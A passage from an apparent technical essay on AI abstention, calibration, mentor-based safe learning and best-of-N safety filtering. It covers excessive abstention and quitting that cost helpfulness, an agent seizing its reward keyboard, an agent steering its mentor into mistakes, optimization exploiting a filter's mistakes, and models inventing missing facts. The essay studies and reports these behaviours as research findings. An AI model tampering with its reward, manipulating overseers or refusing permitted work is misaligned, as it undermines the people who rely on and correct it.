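El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analyze a rule that makes no mistakes if its assumptions hold. The designers start with a list of hypotheses, each of which classifies every possible case, and assume that the true one is on the list. The system discards every hypothesis that conflicts with a labeled example. It then classifies a new case only if all the remaining hypotheses agree on it.

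The true hypothesis fits every example, so the system never discards it. When all the remaining hypotheses agree, their verdict is therefore correct. This guarantee covers every new case, including those unlike the examples, and the system doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other system with this guarantee can have higher coverage. Where two remaining hypotheses disagree, either could be true, so any verdict might be wrong.

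If the only hypotheses are the four rules from Yudkowsky's number game, the system can exclude 8, because none of them includes it. But it has to abstain on 7, because the bare list "3, 5, 13 and 19" leaves it out and the other three rules include it. As long as the bare list is a hypothesis, the system will never accept a number it hasn't seen. If the designers drop the bare list, it will accept 7, 11 and 17.

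The coverage depends on how many hypotheses there are. With $N$ hypotheses and $m$ random examples, the share of cases on which the system abstains is at most

$$\frac{N \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m},$$

except with probability $\delta$. With 1,024 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 71% after 1,000 examples and 0.7% after 100,000. For an ordinary learner, which picks any hypothesis that fits and always answers, the corresponding bound on the error rate grows only with the logarithm of $N$. After 1,000 examples it is already down to about 1%. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that their bound is nearly the best possible in general. If the hypotheses are all the possible settings of a large neural network, $N$ is so enormous that the bound guarantees nothing.

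With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can be zero. Suppose the cases are points on two arcs that bulge toward each other, like the brackets )(, and the true boundary is some straight line between them. For any new point on an arc, there is a line that classifies every example correctly but puts the new point on the wrong side. The lines that fit the examples therefore never all agree about a new point, however many examples the system has seen. This is a worst case, and if the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the share of cases on which the system abstains shrinks toward zero as examples accumulate.

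When the hypotheses are straight lines, the system can decide whether to abstain without checking them one by one. It adds the new point to the examples, first labeled acceptable and then unacceptable, and checks each time whether some line still separates the two groups. If a line does so both times, the system abstains.

Unanimity means little if the true hypothesis is missing from the list, as it is for a burrito maker that has never considered toxins. A single wrong label can also eliminate the true hypothesis. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list. It shows that, under a technical condition, a system that can abstain can do as well as the best hypothesis on the list, and that it abstains less as it sees more examples. This is a weak guarantee if the best hypothesis ignores toxins. Designers who rely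 on agreement therefore don't have to identify the right criterion, but they still need a list that includes it or something close to it.

### Learners that know what they know

A learner that uses the agreement rule can also learn from its abstentions. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) study a learner that receives cases one at a time, possibly from an adversary, and must either answer correctly or reply "I don't know". When it abstains, it is told the right answer, and it may abstain only a limited number of times. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* mentions this kind of learning as a way for an AI to notice where its predictions may be unreliable, so that people can gather training data for those cases.

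A learner with a finite list of hypotheses answers only when all the remaining ones agree. It abstains when at least two disagree, and learning the right answer then rules out at least one of them. With 1,024 hypotheses, it therefore abstains at most 1,023 times.

The learner may need all 1,023 abstentions. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 ingredients is toxic, and each hypothesis names a different one. When the first ingredient arrives, 1,023 hypotheses classify it as safe and one as toxic, so the learner abstains. If the ingredient is safe, the learner eliminates only one hypothesis. If the toxic ingredient comes last, the learner will have abstained on all the others.

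A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can predict whatever most of the remaining hypotheses predict. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 hypotheses it makes at most 10 mistakes, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. In the ingredients example, its only mistake is to call the toxic ingredient safe.

A learner that is never wrong can sometimes get by with only a few abstentions, even with infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose the price of a burrito is the sum of the prices of its fillings. The learner has seen that beans, rice and cheese cost 3 together and that beans alone cost 1. Infinitely many price lists fit, but rice and cheese together cost 2 in all of them, so the learner can give that price. The price of cheese alone differs from list to list, so the learner abstains when asked for it. With three fillings, it abstains at most three times if it is told the correct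 price after each abstention.

Randomness makes this much harder. Under the paper's bound, the learner may have to abstain about 18,400 times to learn how often a biased coin lands heads to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The learner can work out the prices from three burritos only because the sums are exact and it knows that prices add up. Nobody knows of a comparably simple structure for acceptable behavior.

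### Calibration and conformal prediction

Most modern systems produce a probability instead of comparing hypotheses in this way, and Chow's rule works only if that probability is *calibrated*. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but can't say which days will be dry. A system like this would never be sure enough to act. A system can also be better calibrated on some kinds of cases than on others, so *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) has the system abstain where its probabilities are least trustworthy.

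*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee even if the system's probabilities are poor. Suppose the designers have 99 burritos that they know are poisoned, and a program that scores how safe any burrito looks. They accept a new burrito only if it scores higher than all 99. If the new burrito is poisoned and comes from the same source, it is simply the hundredth poisoned burrito, and each of the hundred is equally likely to have the top score. The chance of accepting it is at most

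$$\frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{1}{99+1} = 1\%.$$

This holds no matter how bad the scoring program is, but a bad program will also reject most of the good burritos. To bring the chance down to one in a million, the designers would need 999,999 poisoned burritos.

With positive examples alone, the same reasoning limits only false negatives. If the designers have 99 good burritos and reject any new one that looks stranger than all of them, they will reject at most 1% of good burritos from the same kitchens. This rule doesn't limit how many poisoned burritos they accept.

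When there are many possible answers, conformal prediction produces a set that includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. A system can be designed to act only when the set contains a single answer. But the 99% is an average over all cases, so the error rate may be higher among the cases where the system acts. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) develops a guarantee for those cases.

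These guarantees no longer hold when cases come from a new distribution. A forecaster who is calibrated in Scotland may be badly wrong in Arizona, where the same clouds bring rain less often. In the burrito example, the 1% depended on every poisoned burrito being equally likely to have the top score. If the 99 contained botulinum and the new one contains ricin, the new one might always score higher. Designers can correct for some changes if they know how the new cases differ, but they rarely know this about a situation nobody has seen.

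Even a modest change in the source of the questions can make a confidence cutoff unreliable. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked small language models whether their own answers to trivia questions were right, used labeled questions to convert the replies into probabilities, and kept only answers with a probability above 75%. When the labeled questions came from the same mix as the test questions, 17% of the answers passed the cutoff, and 82% of those were right. When the labeled questions came from one trivia set and the test questions from another, 29% passed, and fewer than 75% of those were right. When the two sets were swapped, the cutoff was too cautious.

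### Why language models guess

Language models often produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers attribute such errors partly to facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's summary of this work, *Why language models hallucinate*, describes hallucinations as avoidable because later training could teach the model to abstain.

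But developers usually grade models in a way that discourages abstaining. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This corresponds to $L = 0$ in Chow's rule, so the model should guess however unlikely it is to be right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) looked at ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. The paper also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

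| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if mistakes cost nothing | Score if a mistake costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, GPT-5-mini scores far higher, though a model that never answered would score higher than both.

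### Whether models respond to the stakes

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can decide whether a guess is worthwhile. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

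It helped to have each model answer twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they were inconsistent. When the question stated no penalty, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, and its right answers from 71% to 61%. The check resembles the agreement rule, but comparing two answers from one model is a much weaker test than comparing all the hypotheses that fit the data, because a model that has learned a falsehood well will repeat it.

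Moon found that smaller open models hardly responded to the stakes. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, increasing the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models were already abstaining so often that they had little room to abstain more, but even without the line, the higher threshold made them abstain slightly less. An evaluator who measured only how often these models abstained could easily have mistaken the effect of the wording for good judgment.

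Moon also trained one model to follow stated thresholds. It answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training, and 31% at the stricter threshold of 50%. At 75% it answered only 1%, but when Moon added an instruction to keep replies short, it answered more than 90%. After training on more thresholds, the model answered fewer questions at stricter thresholds, as it should, but it was still sensitive to that instruction. This safeguard offers little protection if an unrelated instruction can disable it, though these were small models and the newest ones may be more robust.

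### Whether models notice what they can't know

Some questions have no answer that a model could know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. The rate of correct abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknowable facts to almost zero on a medical one, and larger models did hardly any better than small ones.

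Training models to reason at length reduced correct abstentions by 24% on average. Some of these models produced reasoning that identified missing information, then made it up and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent a problem as unsolvable but often fail to abstain. This is somewhat encouraging, because it may be easier to make a model act on uncertainty it already detects than to make it detect uncertainty.

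*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. When asked what such a thing means, six open models invented an answer 33.4% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. They were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing exists. The models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their advantage came from a general reluctance to answer.

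More recent models do much better, but they vary widely. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test by the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, covers factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. It gave a wrong answer on only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 59% right and 5% wrong overall.

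About a quarter of Fable 5.1's answers were therefore wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. At these rates, answering is better than abstaining only if a wrong answer does less than about 3 times as much harm as a right answer does good for Fable 5.1, or about 13 times for Carbon. Both limits are far below the 99 in the earlier example. However, the questions are deliberately hard, and a model might abstain more if told that mistakes were very harmful.

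Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in this test, giving a wrong answer on 4% of the questions it didn't get right. In an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. A model that knows very little can get such a low rate by declining almost every question it can't answer.

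## What the AI does when it is not confident

An AI that isn't confident enough to choose an action can do nothing, which engineers call a *no-op*, or ask a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that chooses the action for it. Both fallbacks can be dangerous. A chatbot can decline to answer a trivia question, but a self-driving car that does nothing because it is unsure about an intersection is still in traffic. Researchers have tried to prove when an AI that relies on these fallbacks will be safe.

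### When stopping is dangerous

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot but would probably make a self-driving car crash on a highway. Designers could write a better fallback for the car, such as pulling over, but this takes expert knowledge and isn't always feasible. Lindner and colleagues regard safe defaults for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

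Stopping halfway can also be worse than never starting. In one of their examples, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. A robot that stops as soon as it becomes unsure may leave the door open.

On an electric grid, shutting down one power plant to protect it can endanger the others. In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, solar plants supplying over 700 megawatts in the Badajoz region disconnected in a single event because the voltage was too high, and nearly 1,000 megawatts more followed within two seconds. The disconnections became self-reinforcing, and the blackout was complete less than 90 seconds after the first ones. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists disconnections as one of many causes, along with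 oscillations and gaps in voltage control. An AI that shut down a power plant whenever conditions looked unfamiliar could do similar damage, and would be most likely to do so when the grid was already in trouble.

Quitting does less harm in office tasks. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks in which the user's instructions left out something important. Allowing the models to quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences raised it by 0.40 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and more than doubled its safety score, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Helpfulness may have fallen so little because the simulator was designed to make the agents fail. Even without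 the option to quit, their helpfulness averaged only about 1 out of 3.

### When asking is dangerous

An AI that asks for help doesn't have to find a safe way to stop, but it needs an answer in time. In December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. However, so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Mobile phone networks failed too, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze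 in an earthquake, flood or fire.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 10 operators can each answer one request a minute, and the cars normally send 5 a minute. If a power failure raises that to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another 40 minutes.

Waymo has enough operators as long as its cars have low confidence at different times, but a power failure lowers the confidence of all the cars at once. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they could proceed "more decisively".

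### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized AI that is cautious by itself and also has a mentor. The AI considers many world-models, which are programs that predict the observation and reward that follow each action. It starts with some degree of belief in each model and updates these beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

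The agent ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then picks the policy, or rule for choosing actions, whose worst case among the models it kept is best:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

The set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ contains the models the AI kept, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward, from 0 to 1, of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true.

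Suppose the agent runs a kitchen and could add a new preservative to its burritos. It assigns 90% probability to a world-model in which the preservative is harmless and 10% to one in which it is toxic.

| Recipe | Reward if harmless | Reward if toxic | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| With preservative | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

An AI that maximizes its average reward adds the preservative. So does a pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.8$, because it gives the "harmless" model 90% probability and can ignore the other model. With $\beta = 0.95$, it has to consider both models, so it makes the usual recipe.

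The agent may still learn about the preservative from its mentor. At each step it picks one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behavior at random, in proportion to their probabilities. It calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were right, and defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anything up to 2, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to the mentor using the preservative. The mentor looks better only if the agent picks both "harmless" and "would use it", which happens $0.9 \times 0.5 = 45\%$ of the time. The mentor's reward then exceeds the agent's worst case by $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$, and the margin is smaller than that 15% of the time. The agent therefore defers on about 7% of its steps.

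If the mentor uses the preservative and nobody falls ill, the agent drops the "toxic" model and starts using the preservative too. If the mentor keeps making the usual recipe, the agent becomes more confident that the mentor would never use the preservative, and it asks less and less often.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2, the agent will choose heads more than half the time.

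### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns any kind of event that has not yet happened in the agent's history. If $\beta$ is high enough, then with high probability the agent will never take the action that makes this event happen for the first time. The designers don't have to describe the event or know that it is bad.

The proof uses a world-model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event hasn't happened, this "doom" model has predicted everything as well as the true one, so the evidence can't count against it. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps it. The worst case for any action that causes the event is then zero, so the agent chooses something else. If the worst case for every action is zero, it defers to the mentor. The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

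$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is its initial belief in the true world-model and $c_E$ is the probability of the doom model relative to the true one.

Suppose the agent initially gives the true model a probability of 1% and the doom model a probability one thousandth as large. To keep the chance of breaking the precedent below 1%, the designers need $1 - \beta$ to be at most one in ten million. They could use less pessimism if the mentor controlled the agent's actions for a while first, since the agent would then start with a stronger belief in the true model.

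The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a $\beta$ high enough to prevent an unfamiliar disaster may also keep the agent from finding an unfamiliar cure. Even a burrito is always new in some respect, such as the moment it was made or the exact beans in it. If $\beta$ is so high that the agent seriously considers that such a difference could be fatal, it will keep deferring until experience rules this out. The agent's initial beliefs and $\beta$ therefore determine which differences matter, much as the weights on different properties determine what counts as similar to a set of examples.

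The theorem also allows the agent to repeat harm that has already happened. If the mentor once served an undercooked burrito, the agent may serve more if doing so increases its reward.

### What the guarantee costs

This agent can run only with very simple world-models, because the calculations are otherwise intractable. The proofs also assume that the true world-model is among those the agent considers, and that it considers models complex enough to detect the event in question. The designers could in principle include every computable world-model, but the calculations would then be intractable. The results about performance hold only in the limit, so we can't tell from them how many questions the agent will ask before it performs that well.

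The agent still maximizes a reward. Suppose an operator in Oxford types the reward in at a keyboard. The agent's experience then fits a world-model in which reward depends on the operator's satisfaction just as well as one in which reward is whatever number someone enters. If the second model is right, the agent would do best to seize the keyboard. An ordinary reward maximizer might try this to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models has no reason to, because seizing the keyboard would earn little reward if the first model is right. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument.

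A system that imitated the mentor and asked for help when unsure might avoid most of the same disasters. Cohen and Hutter still expect the pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe an agent that asks a mentor for help when a situation is unfamiliar, and the mentor shows it what to do. This approach avoids reasoning about whole world-models. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances. If each of 1,000 steps is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through all of them is only $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. The agent never observes these chances, because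 in the real world people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

The agent can learn from the mentor only if advice carries over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization and write it as

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $s$, $\pi^m(s)$ is the action the mentor would take in $s$, and $L$ is a constant. If $L$ is 0.02 and two situations are 0.1 apart, applying the mentor's advice for one situation to the other changes the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.2 percentage points.

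This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 short sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, but which one is safe follows no pattern. An agent that asks the mentor only 1,000 times in a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong on about 45% of its steps. With $L = 1$, each wrong guess carries an average risk of about 1 in 40,000. After 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of having avoided a catastrophe is about 0.001%, while the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

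The agent can succeed if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. It gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following. At random times it asks the mentor what to do, then lowers the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong action. Otherwise it follows a policy picked at random, with higher-weighted policies proportionally more likely to be picked. Before it takes an action, it checks whether the mentor has shown it that action in a sufficiently similar situation, and if not, it asks. The weights make mistakes rare, and the check keeps the risk of each mistake small. The longer the agent is set to run, the smaller its total extra risk compared with the mentor, and the smaller the share of steps on which it asks.

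*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn a reward. The paper illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can only guess which to take, but a mentor can show it. The paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. The agent never observes the reward, but it earns nearly as much as the mentor because it reaches nearly the same kinds of situations as the mentor would.

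The number of questions can still be enormous. If $n$ numbers describe each situation and the agent runs for $T$ steps, the bound on its questions grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Ignoring constant factors, this is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when one number describes a situation, and about 530,000 when ten do. Plaut and colleagues think starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce this considerably. Their agent also needs to measure perfectly how far a situation is from those it has asked about, and they note that detecting unfamiliar cases is a major open problem.

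### Abstaining without a mentor

As AI systems multiply, people may not be able to supervise each one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026; first released in 2025) studies an agent that can only act or abstain. When it acts, it follows an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0. The result of acting changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent learns nothing when it abstains, so it must take some risks to find out where acting is worthwhile.

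Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far from the familiar, no method can guarantee that the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. Suppose the agent will face 1,000 situations, each 1,000 units away from anything familiar, and the result of acting can change by 1 per unit. Acting might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the agent has no reason to favor either possibility. If it never acts, it may forgo a total of 1,000, but acting even once to find out may lose it 999.

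When some situations are closer than others to familiar cases, the algorithm draws a trusted region around those cases and abstains outside it. It divides the region into small boxes and acts in each box until the results show that acting there is harmful. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average loss compared with the best possible choices shrinks toward zero.

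The radius of the trusted region is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, which is about 14 units for a million steps and about 21 for a billion. With the same rate of change, the loss from a single mistake in a million-step run is therefore at most about 14. The algorithm accepts larger mistakes when it has more time to make up for them, which makes sense for money but not for deaths. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable, however long the agent runs. They also assume that abstaining is always safe, so the guarantee doesn't cover the car on the highway.

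### What the mentor has to supply

Plaut and colleagues' agent has no criterion of harm. It would behave the same way under any definition of catastrophe, and the guarantee holds for every definition that fits the assumption about similar situations. This is strong evidence that an AI can avoid disasters without knowing what makes them disasters. But the measure of similarity has to reflect some of what a criterion would contain. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 millimeters and the other 3.1. These normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimeters, the measure would have to treat the two spots as very different.

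The mentor has to supply most of the remaining knowledge, but only by acting. Cohen and Hutter prefer this to having the mentor veto the AI's plans, because a person may fail to recognize a dangerous plan and still never carry one out by accident. The AI also doesn't have to phrase a question, which removes part of Armstrong's worry that asking well requires knowing people's values. The mentor only needs to find a safe action in each situation that comes up, which is much easier than supplying an ideal criterion.

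The AI is only guaranteed to be about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor is 99.99% safe at each step, even an AI that copies it perfectly has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid uses for which no such mentor exists. Situations unfamiliar to an AI, such as copying minds into computers, will often be new to people too.

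An AI can also change which decisions its mentor faces. Suppose an observer in the coin example is testing whether the choices come from a fair coin. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% sure that the coin was biased. With the pessimistic agent, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually, however high $\beta$ is. The precedent theorem still holds, because when $\beta$ is close to 1, the toss that finally convinces the observer is almost always the mentor's own. Similarly, an AI could rearrange a kitchen in small, familiar steps until a cook following the usual routine picks up the wrong bottle.

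## Whether caution survives strong optimization

An AI that takes only familiar steps can still do harm if it searches hard enough among them. Yudkowsky raised this objection to his own proposal on Arbital. He hoped that an AI with a conservative concept would stay near the middle of what people had approved, away from the extremes where simple concepts fail. But he warned that safety would then depend entirely on the definition of "conservative", because a powerful search would find any loophole in it. If the definition accepts a trillion recipes and one contains a poison that improves the taste, an AI looking for the tastiest accepted recipe will choose that one.

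As a patch, Yudkowsky suggested that if only one accepted recipe has the special property the AI is searching for, such as tasting far better than all the others, the AI should count that recipe as unusual and not make it. He saw that this might rule out too much, because every burrito the AI plans to make is special at least in having been planned by the AI.

### What a search finds in a filter's mistakes

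Many language model systems use best-of-N sampling with a cautious filter. They sample N answers, discard those that a learned safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest score from a reward model. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study how this method fails. The filter mistakenly accepts some unsafe answers, which they call contamination. Choosing the highest-scoring answer can then select unsafe answers much more often than their share of the accepted answers would suggest, which they call amplification.

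Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer. The system returns one of them whenever at least one turns up in the sample, so the chance of an unsafe result is

$$1 - 0.99^N.$$

If 1% of answers are unsafe but pass the safety filter, the chance of drawing at least one is 1% for a single sample, about 63% for 100 and about 99% for 500. If such answers are only one in a million, the chance reaches 95% after about three million samples. A more accurate filter therefore delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. Wachi and colleagues prove that a large enough N can make an unsafe result nearly certain even when the average errors of both the safety model and the reward model are arbitrarily small, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem.

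Unsafe answers don't have to outscore every safe one. It is enough that they dominate among the very highest scores. Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the chance that a sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same chance for an unsafe answer. If some threshold $t_N$ rises with N in such a way that

$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N\,\Psi_B(t_N) \to \infty,$$

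the chance of an unsafe result approaches 100%. In other words, a large sample will contain many unsafe answers above the threshold and almost certainly no safe ones. This happens, for example, when the reward model's errors follow a bell curve that is wider for unsafe answers than for safe ones. The wider curve produces more extreme overestimates, and with enough samples these matter more than how rare the unsafe answers are.

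Wachi and colleagues simulated such a case. Safe answers that passed the filter made up 39% of the total and had a true value of 0.8. Unsafe answers that passed made up 1% and had a true value of 0.2. The filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as spread out for the unsafe answers as for the safe ones. With one sample, about 2% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were, and the average true value had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. But when the errors were equally spread out for both kinds, the safe answers had the higher scores, so the unsafe rate fell to zero by 32 samples.

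### Limiting the concentration

A system that picks at random from the accepted answers has no amplification, so designers can limit the damage by keeping the system close to a random pick. Wachi and colleagues measure the departure from random by

$$C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the chance that a random pick gives answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the chance that the system gives it. For a random pick, $C = 1$. For a system that picks at random from one fifth of the accepted answers, $C = 5$. If a share $\kappa$ of the accepted answers is unsafe, the system's chance of an unsafe result differs from $\kappa$ by at most

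$$\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

With $\kappa = 1\%$ and $C = 5$, the result is unsafe at most 21% of the time, however many samples the system draws. For a quantilizer that makes no answer more than five times as likely, the limit is 5%. The limit based on $C$ is looser because $C$ is a kind of average, so a system can keep $C$ low while making a few rare answers far more likely.

Neither limit removes unsafe answers that the filter has already accepted. If 9% of the accepted answers are unsafe, a random pick from them is unsafe 9% of the time. Keeping close to a random pick also prevents the system from using the score to avoid unsafe answers in cases where that would have worked.

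Both effects appeared when Wachi and colleagues tested real language models. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 714 prompts from collections designed to draw out harmful answers, and sampled 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a separate classifier from HarmBench determined which were actually unsafe. They ranked the same answers with two different reward models, Beaver and Skywork. A result could be unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter or because an unsafe one outscored all the safe ones.

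| Ranking and sample size | No safe answer available | Unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either reward model, N = 1 | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Beaver, N = 256 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Skywork, N = 256 | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

More search made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. The answers and the filter were the same, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. Wachi and colleagues also tried a method that limits how much more likely any answer can become. With Beaver, its rate of unsafe answers stayed closer to that of a random pick. With Skywork, it gave unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, which was worse than picking the highest-scoring answer.

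The amplification in this experiment was modest. Most of the 13.4% was already present with a single sample, so a better filter would have helped more than a weaker search. Some of the 9.1% may also be mistakes by the HarmBench classifier, since nobody checked by hand which answers were unsafe. But drawing 256 samples is a weak search, and the theorem is about what happens as the search grows.

### Staying close to a base model

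To penalize a trained model for drifting from its base model, developers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the trained model takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the base model takes it with probability $\pi_0(a)$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

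*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) defines the training objective as the reward at each step minus $\alpha$ times this divergence. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the model closer to its base.

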